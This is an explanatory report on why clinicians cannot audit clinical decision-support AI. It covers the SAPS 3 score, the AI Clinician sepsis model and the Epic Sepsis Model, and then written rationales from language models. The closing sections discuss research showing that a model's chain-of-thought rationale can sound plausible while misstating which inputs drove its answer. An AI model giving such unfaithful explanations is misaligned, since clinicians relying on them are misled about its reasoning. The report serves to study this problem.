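# Opacity of clinical decision-support AI: what clinicians cannot check about its inputs and training population

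## What would a clinician have to know to audit a recommendation?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a score, an alert, a recommendation or a written answer about a particular patient. Older forms are point scores that a doctor can add up by hand. Newer systems learn from large collections of patient records or medical text, and many are opaque, meaning the clinician cannot find out why the model produced a given output. Auditing a recommendation means finding out which patient information it was based on and whether the model learned from patients similar to the one being treated.

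The software comes in three main kinds. Risk scores estimate the probability of an event, such as death in hospital. Treatment recommenders propose an action, such as a drug and its dose. Some use reinforcement learning, which derives a rule for choosing treatments from records of past treatments and their outcomes. Language-model assistants take a typed question or a set of clinical notes and return prose, often with reasons. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) counts risk prediction and treatment planning among the tasks on which deep learning has performed impressively, and adds that even the designers of such systems have often been unable to understand how they work.

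A hypothetical patient in an intensive care unit (ICU) has known heart failure and septic shock, a severe reaction to infection in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, is 58 mmHg. Lactate, which builds up when tissues get too little oxygen, is 4.2 mmol/L, and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, is 2.1 mg/dL. A decision-support system recommends a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels) and no more intravenous fluid.

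The vasopressor is easy to defend. ICU Management & Practice (2026) reports that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 international treatment guidelines set a target of at least 65 mmHg for mean arterial pressure. The fluid advice is more open to dispute. According to *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis*, the same guidelines suggest at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence, and the panel could recommend neither a liberal nor a restrictive strategy for patients who need more help after that. Heart failure complicates the choice because a weak heart may not cope with the added volume. Clinicians often withhold the full amount from patients with heart failure, yet *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* cites many observational studies and trials that found no significant difference in complications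 between these patients and others.

The clinician therefore needs to know how much the heart failure counted and whether the model was trained on patients like this one. If the heart failure was the main reason for the advice, the clinician can weigh that against the evidence on fluid and an examination of the patient. If it played no part, the advice needs another justification, and the software may never have received the diagnosis. If few people in the training population had both septic shock and heart failure, the advice is an extrapolation from people whose hearts tolerate fluid better.

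### A score with readable weights

The Simplified Acute Physiology Score 3 (SAPS 3) illustrates a full answer to the first question. It estimates a patient's probability of dying in hospital from 20 variables recorded around admission to intensive care. Each variable adds or, in a few cases, subtracts a fixed number of points, and the whole model fits on a score sheet.

| The invented patient | Points in SAPS 3 |
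|---|---|
| Chronic heart failure, if in the most severe class (NYHA IV) | 6 |
| Creatinine 2.1 mg/dL | 7 |
| Septic shock as a reason for admission | 5 |
| Mean arterial pressure 58 mmHg | Not an input (the score uses systolic pressure) |
| Lactate 4.2 mmol/L | Not an input |

Heart failure adds six points, slightly fewer than the creatinine, and lactate adds none. The sheet also shows that heart failure milder than class IV adds no points, a detail a clinician might easily get wrong.

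Moreno, Metnitz and colleagues (2005), in *SAPS 3*, published the equation that turns the total into a probability of death:

logit = −32.6659 + 7.3068 × ln(score + 20.5958)

probability = e^logit / (1 + e^logit)

Suppose the patient's other items come to 60 points. The six points for heart failure then raise the predicted risk of death from 36% to 48%. For a less sick patient whose other items come to 40, they raise it from 6% to 12%. Anyone with a calculator can check this. SAPS 3 does not give advice about fluid, so the six points measure only the weight of heart failure in a prediction of death. Machine learning can produce scores of the same form. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports short additive scores that perform on par with black-box models.

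The second question is harder even here, because the score sheet has no information about the patients used to derive the points. A clinician has to find that in the development paper, where Moreno and colleagues describe 16,784 patients admitted to 303 ICUs between 14 October and 15 December 2002. AIDS earns eight points, more than heart failure, but the score sheet doesn't show that only 81 patients in the sample had it.

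The model also fit some regions better than others. Observed deaths were 0.96 times the predicted number in Northern Europe and 1.30 times in Central and South America. The developers responded with separate equations for the world's major regions, but no African unit had taken part. Van der Merwe, Kapp and colleagues (2020), in *The SAPS 3 score as a predictor of hospital mortality*, later applied the score to 829 admissions at one South African ICU. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 1.002 overall, but 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.37) among the 251 patients with sepsis or septic shock and 1.31 among the 209 who required a vasopressor. The invented patient would fall into both groups.

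These ratios could have causes other than a training population unsuited to South Africa. The researchers suggest that patients with sepsis in poorer countries may get antibiotics and resuscitation late, in which case the problem could be delayed care rather than the score. The score also uses values from the first hour, and some patients may have deteriorated after that. Still, a clinician who had seen only the overall figure would have had no reason to doubt the prediction for a patient in septic shock.

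The age of the data is another problem for any training population. The original SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, is based on data from the 1990s, according to *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, whereas its recent successor is based on more than three million contemporary ICU admissions.

### What changes with more parameters

SAPS 3 is readable partly because it is short, but mostly because it is additive. Moreno and colleagues tested whether interactions between variables, where the effect of one depends on the value of another, would improve the predictions, and found that they contributed little. Heart failure therefore adds six points whatever the patient's creatinine. Interactions would have made the sheet much harder to use, since twenty yes-or-no inputs can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes.

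A neural network contains interactions of this sort throughout. It multiplies each input by many weights, adds up the products, applies a function that bends or cuts off the sums, and passes the results to another layer that does the same. After a few layers, heart failure no longer has a weight of its own. Its effect depends on the lactate, the creatinine and everything else in the record, and it may raise the output for one patient and lower it for the next. With thousands of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), someone could still write out the calculation, but reading it would explain very little. With billions, as in a large language model, the calculation is too long to read. A language model may also have no separate field for the diagnosis, in which case "known heart failure" is a phrase in a note, and its effect varies with the words around it.

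In their 2023 article, Hatherley and colleagues attribute opacity to concealment by companies or governments and users' lack of technical knowledge, as well as to complexity. The remedies differ. A developer can end secrecy by publishing the model, and a hospital can make up for missing expertise by hiring a statistician, but neither step makes a billion parameters intelligible. The three sources also affect people differently. A developer can see the details it keeps secret from a hospital, but both may have the same difficulty with the model's complexity.

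The clinician's two questions correspond roughly to two kinds of opacity that Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) distinguish in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. Inference opacity means that experts who inspect a model cannot say why an input led to an output, and training opacity means that they cannot say how the training data led to the parameters. Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to models being too large to hold in human short-term memory, and training opacity to learning algorithms being sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order in which the examples arrive.

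Part of the question about similar patients is simpler than training opacity, however. Anyone who holds the training records can count how many people in them had septic shock and heart failure. But even a developer with every record may be unable to determine how much those people influenced the advice for this patient. A complete list of the training population would therefore tell the clinician whether the model could have learned from similar patients, but not whether it did.

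A clinician would similarly have to distinguish an input's priority for one patient from its average priority over many. An explanation of a single output is usually called local, and an explanation of a model's general behaviour is called global. In SAPS 3, AIDS adds eight points for a patient who has it, but so few patients in the development sample did that its average contribution was about 0.04 of a point. A developer's chart of the most important variables would probably leave it out, which would mislead a clinician treating a patient with AIDS. The same could happen with heart failure in a sepsis model if most of the patients in the average had healthy hearts.

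### Faithful and plausible explanations

Many opaque systems come with explanations. An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what drove the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Suppose a system explains its advice by stating that heart failure limits the patient's tolerance of fluid. Most intensive care doctors would find that plausible, but the explanation is unfaithful if the system would have given the same advice for a patient with a healthy heart. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If the advice depended on the hour at which someone ordered the lactate test, a faithful explanation would look absurd to the clinician, but it would help them judge whether to trust the advice.

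Clinicians can misread explanations of a model's output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses heat maps, which colour the regions of a medical image that mattered most to a model. A heat map does not show why a region mattered, and clinicians are likely to assume that the model relied on whatever they would have looked for themselves. Hatherley and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models.

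The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom both articles discuss, goes further. She argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model. Holm answers with the ideal gas law, which simplifies the behaviour of real gases but still explains much of it. Rudin's argument is a good objection to anyone who claims to have explained the whole computation, but the clinician's question is narrower. The statement "Without the heart failure, the system would have advised more fluid" can be exactly true while leaving out nearly everything about the model. The clinician still needs some way to check the statement, and can't judge whether it is true by how plausible it sounds.

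On what Holm calls the Validation View, clinicians need none of this information, and may rely on an opaque system once it has passed the kind of testing that drugs and devices undergo. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but argues that when doctor and patient decide together, the patient needs to hear why one option ranks above another. The South African figures suggest a more practical problem. A validation result applies to the patients who took part, and may not hold for every subgroup of them, so a clinician who relies on validation still has to ask whether it covered patients like the one being treated.

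### What an audit needs, and who has it

An audit draws on five kinds of access. Repeated queries show whether the same patient gets the same advice twice. Control of the inputs lets an auditor change only the heart failure entry and see whether the advice changes. Access to the model itself lets the auditor study its calculations directly, and access to the training data lets them count similar patients. The auditor also needs outcomes, meaning what later happened to patients, to judge whether the predictions were accurate or the advice did any good.

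| | Clinician at the bedside | Hospital | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries | Limited, except with a chat assistant | Yes, if the contract includes a test copy | Yes | Seldom at first hand |
| Control of the inputs | Only where the clinician types them in | Yes, in a test copy | Yes | Mostly through tests that the developer runs |
| The model | Only for published scores | Seldom | Yes, unless another company supplies it | Documents more often than parameters |
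| Training data | A summary at most | Only what its own patients contributed | Usually, though not for a bought-in language model | A summary |
| Outcomes | Own patients | Own patients | Only from partner hospitals or studies | Submitted studies and incident reports |

Clinicians are least able to audit a recommendation when the software takes its data straight from the electronic record. To find out how a heart failure diagnosis affected the recommendation, someone would have to delete it from the chart of a critically ill patient, which no hospital should allow. A chat assistant is easier to test because the clinician can retype the case without the diagnosis, but the clinician still cannot inspect the model or its training texts. A regulator can in principle demand more information than it normally receives, though how much more depends on the disclosure duties in force.

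Hospitals are better placed to audit a recommendation than they may realise, because they have their own patients' outcomes. Van der Merwe and colleagues needed only a published score and a year of their own unit's records, without any of the original training data, to find the excess deaths in sepsis. The main constraint is sample size. They caution that few institutions have enough data to develop robust models of their own, and a 16-bed unit that admits about 250 patients with sepsis a year will see far fewer who also have heart failure.

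## What does a sepsis treatment model hide from its users?

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from one set of hospital records and tested it on another (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment advice, calls it the most prominent example of its approach.

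A doctor at the bedside would receive only two recommended doses from the model. Those doses depend on a series of decisions that the developers made beforehand, most of which could reasonably have gone another way. Little of this opacity comes from secrecy, since the developers released their code through Imperial College London's *The AI Clinician*, and other researchers can obtain the training records from the organisation that holds them.

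### From patient records to two doses

The training records come from MIMIC-III, a database of 61,532 intensive care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Komorowski and colleagues kept 17,083 admissions that met the criteria for sepsis and trained the model on a random 80% of them. Heart failure was present in 30.5% of the sepsis admissions, so the training population would have included many people who, like the invented patient, had heart failure. The published figures don't include how many of them were also in septic shock.

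The developers left out patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment. These were patients whose doctors had stopped a vasopressor by the end of the data collection period and who died within the next 24 hours. This exclusion makes sense because an algorithm that rewards survival would otherwise treat end-of-life care as a failed attempt to save a life. But the rule may also have removed patients who came off the drug because they were improving and then died unexpectedly. Users cannot tell how the rule affected the model's advice.

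The system takes 48 inputs for each patient, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, fluid balance, and the fluids and vasopressors already given. Intensive care records have many gaps, so the developers carried the last measurement forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps in the training data with estimates from similar patients. A lactate value in the training data may therefore be several hours old, or an estimate for a patient whose lactate nobody measured.

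The developers then cut each stay into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Within a step they averaged measurements such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. Averaging can hide dangerously low blood pressure. If a patient's mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg for two hours and 78 mmHg for the next two, the average is 68 mmHg, above the guideline target of 65.

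Next, a clustering algorithm called k-means sorted all the four-hour steps into 750 groups with similar values across the inputs, and each group became a patient state. To make a recommendation, the system finds the state whose centre is nearest to the patient's values and gives the same advice to everyone in that state. Two patients who are alike except that one has heart failure can fall into the same state, in which case the diagnosis has no effect on the recommendation. Komorowski and colleagues checked how diagnostic codes were distributed across the states and concluded that the states captured medical history "to some extent".

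The states also include very little of the patient's history. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and the treatment. Some inputs, such as the cumulative fluid balance, reflect earlier events, but a patient who has been in shock for 20 hours and one who has just deteriorated may get identical advice if their current numbers match.

The model simplifies treatments in a similar way. The developers divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which makes a grid of 25 possible dose pairs. The fluid levels are zero, 1–50, 50–180, 180–530 and more than 530 mL per four hours. A doctor who follows the guideline suggestion of 30 mL/kg would give a 70 kg patient 2,100 mL, which falls in the same level as 600 mL. The user sees the median dose of the recommended cell, which looks much more precise than the choice behind it. The grid also converts vasopressin,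 adrenaline and other vasopressors into an equivalent dose of noradrenaline, so the system can recommend more vasopressor but not which one to use.

The algorithm ranks the dose pairs using a reward of +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. A discount factor of 0.99 per step makes later outcomes count slightly less. The reward does not depend on whether the patient left hospital with working kidneys or spent weeks on a ventilator, so it gives no basis for choosing between two treatments with equal survival, even if patients recover much better after one of them.

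The learning itself is mostly counting. For each state and dose pair, the developers counted how often patients moved to each other state four hours later, and turned the counts into probabilities. The value of giving dose pair *a* in state *s* is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, T is the probability of moving to s′, R is the reward on arrival, and V is the value of continuing from there under the policy. The algorithm starts from a random policy, calculates the values, switches each state to its best dose pair, and repeats until nothing changes. The final policy is a table with one dose pair for each of the 750 states.

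Some entries are based on few examples. The developers excluded transitions that they had seen fewer than five times, so that the system could choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) later defended the system in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended pair more than 5% of the time. They offered this as evidence of safety, and it does show that the policy usually stays within ordinary practice. But in the other 237 states, doctors chose the recommended pair 5% of the time or less. The training set averages roughly 260 four-hour steps per state, so in a state of average size, such a recommendation would draw on about 13 examples at most. In either case, the doctor sees a dose but not the number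 of examples behind it or the value of the second-best option.

### Testing a policy that nobody had followed

No patient had received treatment under the AI Clinician's policy, so the developers had to estimate its results from records of what doctors had done. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the new policy. At each step it divides the probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose pair by the probability that doctors give it in that state. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay:

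weight = Π [π_AI(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)]

If the policy always picked a single dose pair at each step, the evaluation would give zero weight to any patient who ever received a different one, which would exclude almost everybody. The developers therefore evaluated a softened version that picks the preferred pair 99% of the time and splits the other 1% among the alternatives. If 24 alternatives share that 1% equally, a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. The average stay had about 14 steps, so the estimate can rest on a small minority of patients whose doctors agreed with the policy at nearly every step.

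The main test used 79,073 admissions from 128 American ICUs in a database called eRI, all at hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. On a scale from −100 to +100, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the AI policy's value at 84.5 (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7) and the doctors' at 56.9 (54.7 to 58.8), a large difference.

However, the developers chose this policy by repeating the clustering and training 500 times and selecting the model with the highest lower confidence bound on the Boston patients held back from training. They also checked how much the comparison depended on the way they had modelled the doctors. Holding the AI policy fixed, they compared it with 500 versions of the doctors' policy. The AI met their standard for a clear advantage, a lower bound above the doctors' upper bound, in 66.4% of these comparisons.

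Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Vasopressor doses matched closely 58% of the time. But doctors gave these patients a vasopressor only 17% of the time, and the AI policy would have recommended one 30% of the time, so at least 53% of the time neither involved any vasopressor. Most of the matches must therefore have been cases where no vasopressor was given or recommended, which are more common among patients who are less ill. The analysis also averaged each patient's dose differences over the stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less would count as a perfect match, as they pointed out themselves in 2019.

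Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in early 2019. According to its developers, Komorowski and colleagues, one objection was that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most repetitions of the evaluation. This seemed to discredit the evaluation method, because nobody would treat septic shock that way. The developers replied that importance sampling discards patients who received drugs when it evaluates a no-drug policy, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that this effect could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the model recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them.

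The reply is right about the no-drug policy, and it rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the AI Clinician scores well by doing nothing. It doesn't show which patients counted most in the AI Clinician's own score. Patients whose treatment matched the policy for 14 steps may have differed from the rest in ways that the 48 inputs don't record, and the reply doesn't give the number of such patients. The developers acknowledged that it is very difficult to evaluate one policy using records of patients treated under another.

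Other parts of the critique were weaker. Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the system with their own model and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors. As the developers objected, this sample excludes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. The critics also complained that nearly two-thirds of the developers' patients had never received a vasopressor and so didn't need the system, but this assumes that their doctors were right not to give one. The two sides also disagreed about the quality of the test data, which no bedside user could check. The developers had excluded 331 of the 459 ICUs in eRI because of poor recording, and had found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for noradrenaline prescriptions in the raw data. They considered the exclusions good practice because they had fixed the criteria in advance, but the exclusions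 still limit the result to hospitals that keep good records.

The developers described the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and called for prospective trials.

### A list of hazards

Several of the AI Clinician's developers later joined safety engineers to test it for hazardous decisions. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four such decisions from the literature and expert opinion, and counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III.

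| Hazardous decision | Data points with a patient at risk | Doctors made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, with arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low arterial and low central venous pressure | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, with normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres already retained | 9,409 | 37.4% |

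Doctors made one of these hazardous choices at 21,489 data points, and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, about 6% fewer. The difference was statistically significant for three of the hazards but not for the one listed third in the table. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, a value they chose by trial and error. The retrained system recommended a hazardous choice at 18,929 data points, 12% fewer than the doctors. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, though the penalties alone would lower the score.

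This kind of test can be run without an explanation of the model. Anyone with a working copy and suitable records could repeat it, and a hospital could add its own hazards. But it finds only the hazards on the list. At 58 mmHg, the invented patient meets none of the table's four hazard definitions, and none of them includes heart failure.

The comparison with doctors also has a weakness, because some of their "unsafe" decisions may have been good ones, made for reasons that the database doesn't contain. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest that they may have decided to tolerate it in people who were otherwise fairly well.

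### When a later reading enters the patient state

The hazard assessment used the same data preparation process as the original study, including the division into time steps, so an error in that process would affect training, evaluation and the safety assessment.

*Off by a beat*, by Tang and colleagues (2026), deals with one such error, misaligned time indexing, which pairs treatments with the wrong measurements. In the following timeline, a doctor sees a pressure of 58 mmHg and starts a vasopressor at 12:10.

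| Time step | Average arterial pressure | Vasopressor | Pressure paired with the treatment, if misaligned | Pressure known when the step began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | 58 mmHg | None | 58 mmHg | No earlier record |
| 12:00–16:00 | 72 mmHg | Started at 12:10 | 72 mmHg | 58 mmHg |
| 16:00–20:00 | 74 mmHg | Continued | 74 mmHg | 72 mmHg |

If the software pairs each treatment with measurements from the same four hours, the second row describes a doctor who gave a vasopressor to a patient with a pressure of 72, most of which the drug itself produced. Patients who respond to a vasopressor then appear in the data as people who were never very ill, while those who do not respond remain in the low-pressure states. In mild states the drug will look better than it really is, and in severe states it will look worse. In use, the system would have to recommend a treatment at 12:00, when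 the only pressure available is 58, and it would look up a state whose training examples had been sorted by how patients responded to the drug.

According to its published description, the AI Clinician summarises both measurements and doses over four-hour steps, and the description mentions no offset between them. The model's inputs include the fluids and vasopressors a patient has received, so a state that covers the same hours as the treatment could contain the treatment itself. Komorowski and colleagues recognised part of this problem, which is that the database records laboratory results at the time of the blood sample, so the AI Clinician could use some results before a doctor would have had them. When they moved the slower laboratory tests four hours later in the eRI data, the estimated value hardly changed, at 85.1. This is useful evidence about those tests, but not about blood pressure,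 urine output or the doses. They also changed only the test data, after the policy had been trained on the original timing.

Ordinary validation would not reveal the fault. If the same program prepares the test records, even those from another hospital, their states also contain later readings, and the policy gets the same unfair advantage it had in training. The fault would show only if someone rebuilt the records from the information available at each decision, or ran the system on live patients.

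Accurately ranking the inputs by their influence would not reveal the error either. In the timeline, the model used a mean arterial pressure measured after the decision. A faithful explanation would state that mean arterial pressure had the greatest effect on the recommendation. A clinician would find that reasonable and could not tell that the measurement came too late, because the input's name does not include the time it was taken.

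To find out which inputs mattered most to the AI Clinician's recommendations, its developers trained a separate model, a random forest, to predict when the policy would recommend each drug, and ranked the inputs by their importance to that prediction. They concluded that the decisions relied mainly on "sensible clinical and biological parameters". In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues agreed with their critics that the ranking did not explain the advice for an individual patient. Even a perfect ranking for every patient, though, would only have listed the names of the same sensible parameters.

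### How long should a time step be?

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) show in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that the obvious remedy, pairing each treatment with measurements from the previous step (the last column of the timeline), can introduce a different error. Suppose a patient's blood pressure was normal until noon and fell at 13:00, and the doctor responded by starting the drug at 13:10. Pairing the drug with the previous step's measurements makes it look as if the doctor gave the drug when the pressure was normal and the drug then caused the fall.

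Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin, using records of intensive care patients on continuous infusions. They looked at glucose readings followed by an insulin change within the same time step. Even with one-hour steps, more than 70% of these pairs appeared in reverse causal order, and the proportion rose with longer steps. Averaging also concealed many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

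They then trained three algorithms on data from 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator, where they could compare predicted results with what happened next. Systems trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they learned from, and up to 60% worse than systems trained on the original timings. Yet retrospective evaluation on data with two-hour or four-hour steps predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the systems achieved.

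How far this applies to sepsis is uncertain. The simulator is much simpler than a patient in septic shock, and its decision times were random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues also tested only algorithms that learn without an explicit table of transition probabilities, but the AI Clinician uses one. Still, the practice they criticise is widespread. Of 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 had resampled their data into regular intervals, and four-hour steps are standard in sepsis research.

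The direct evidence from sepsis is more mixed. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours with otherwise identical methods. The ranking changed with the learning setup, but one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall when used with a static model of the doctors' behaviour. This comparison also relied on past records. In 2019, the AI Clinician's developers conceded that its four-hour steps were "quite coarse", but defended them as a compromise between the amount of data available and the need to follow rapid changes. This was reasonable, but a doctor who receives the recommendation would not know that another reasonable step size might have produced a different dose.

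### A deployed score: the Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model raises some of the same problems in software that hospitals have used. The American company Epic supplies it as part of its electronic record system to estimate the risk that a patient has or will develop sepsis. Unlike the AI Clinician, it is proprietary, so hospitals adopted it without being able to examine the full model.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is chance. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed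 67% of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

Even 0.63 may overstate the model's accuracy, because some of its inputs reflect what clinicians already think. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and a model that uses such orders can raise the score without telling the doctor anything new. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the area under the curve fell to about 0.5 when only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the sepsis were counted. As with the misaligned blood pressure, a correct list of inputs would not have looked alarming, because antibiotic orders are closely related to sepsis. The problem is that they can enter the record after a doctor already suspects it.

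The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was revising the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Local training should make the training population more like the patients the model is used on. But because each hospital would then have its own version, validation at one hospital may be of little use in judging the version at another.

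### Prospective tests

Hospitals could check the Epic score against later diagnoses because it was already running on their patients. Treatment recommenders are harder to test, since the outcome depends on whether doctors follow the advice. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026. Three had evaluated a model in a prospective human trial, at least one of them for insulin dosing rather than sepsis. Two others used simulators, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records.

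Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the AI Clinician's developers planned to trial it in UK hospitals and eventually commercialise it. But the 2022 safety assessment still compared its recommendations with decisions doctors had already made.

More recently, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning for a narrower decision, when to add vasopressin in patients already receiving noradrenaline. The resulting rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment resembled the rule were less likely to die in hospital. A doctor can debate a recommendation about one drug more easily than a grid cell that pools several drugs, but this evidence is retrospective too, and a randomised trial would have to show whether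 following the rule saves lives.

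## Does a written rationale say which inputs drove the recommendation?

The AI Clinician and the Epic score give a clinician numbers without reasons. A language-model assistant can add a rationale, meaning the reasons it writes for its answer, including any step-by-step reasoning it shows. For the invented patient in septic shock, it might write: "Mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg, below the target of 65, and lactate is 4.2 mmol/L. The patient weighs 70 kg and has already received 2,100 mL of fluid, the suggested 30 mL/kg. Heart failure limits the patient's tolerance of more fluid, so start noradrenaline and give no further fluid."

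### What a reader can check

A clinician can verify most of that paragraph. The chart contains the pressure, lactate, weight and fluid total, the guideline contains the target, and 30 times 70 is 2,100. A careful reader might also notice that the rationale leaves out the creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL, or that the heart failure entry is ten years old and a later heart scan was normal. Either discovery could change the treatment, and a dose without a rationale would not have given the clinician the same chance to make it.

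Errors in written rationales are common enough to be worth checking for. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, used OpenAI's o3 model to check rationales that four other models wrote for three tasks based on hospital records. It flagged unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's rationales and in 23% to 28% of those from the other three. Three of the models left out important facts in 3% of rationales or fewer, but Me-LLaMA, a model trained on medical text, did so in 88%. A clinical expert who reviewed a random sample of 200 agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 had flagged, but this doesn't show how many errors o3 missed.

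The expert also found rationales that treated a past condition as a current one. A rationale containing "known heart failure" could reflect this mistake. In a separate analysis, rationales that ended in wrong answers contained disproportionately many numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations, so it is sensible to check these first.

All of these checks compare the rationale with the chart or with medical knowledge, so they can show that it is accurate and medically sound, but not that it identifies the inputs that drove the recommendation.

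### Why the text is not a record of the computation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a likely continuation from all the text so far, including the patient's notes. It produces the sentence about heart failure in the same way as the recommendation. It was trained on explanations that people had written, and usually also on ratings from people who could judge whether an explanation sounded right but not whether it reflected how the model reached its answer. Medical texts often mention that a weak heart tolerates fluid badly, so a model trained on them may write that sentence about any patient with heart failure, whatever led to the advice.

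An assistant's written reasons can influence its advice only if they come first, because the model then calculates the advice from text that includes them. Wu and colleagues found signs of this influence when they compared 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning (often called chain of thought). Average scores fell in 82 of the models when they had to reason in writing, and GPT-4o's fell from 44.2 to 40.7. So a request for a rationale may change the recommendation as well as explain it. But the model can still draw on the patient's notes directly, without going through the written reasons.

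McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, express this as a probability distribution over pairs of outputs:

P(a, e | x, θ, p, d, u)

Here *a* is the answer, *e* the explanation, *x* the question, θ the model's parameters, *p* the style of prompt, *d* any worked examples in the prompt, and *u* the randomness in generating text. The answer and the explanation depend on the same things, but not necessarily in the same way. For example, heart failure could have a large effect on the explanation and almost none on the answer.

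A rationale is even less informative about the training population. Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly for each batch of text. It doesn't produce a register of patients that the model could consult, and no parameter stores the number of people who had both septic shock and heart failure. A model may be able to reproduce fragments of its training text, but those fragments don't show how many such patients the text included. If a clinician asks whether the model learned from patients like this one, the reply can only come from what the training text said about such models, from documents the developer put in the prompt, or from a plausible guess. A reply based on the developer's documents could be accurate, but the clinician would do better to read them directly.

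### Models that can report their own weights

A model may still describe its own decisions correctly. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give each factor in a choice a particular weight, then asked the models what weights they were using. The reported weights correlated meaningfully with the ones that guided the choices across a wide variety of scenarios, and further training on examples of accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate.

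Guessing from general knowledge of what people tend to prefer would not have produced the trained models' accurate reports. To check, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had never been trained on the new weights. The weights these models reported had almost no correlation with those of the trained models (0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini). The comparison doesn't show how well the original models could report their own weights, a question closer to a hospital's situation. The researchers say they are agnostic about whether the trained models introspected.

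The result depended on favourable conditions. The researchers had chosen the weights, so they knew the right answer, and the factors were quantities that a model could list and score. Nobody knows in advance how much heart failure affects a commercial assistant's advice on fluid. To check whether the assistant's report was accurate, someone would have to vary the diagnosis and see how the advice changed, which would answer the clinician's question directly. Still, the study is a good reason to reject the claim that models' reports about themselves are always uninformative, and it suggests that developers could train models to report more accurately.

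### Measuring faithfulness concept by concept

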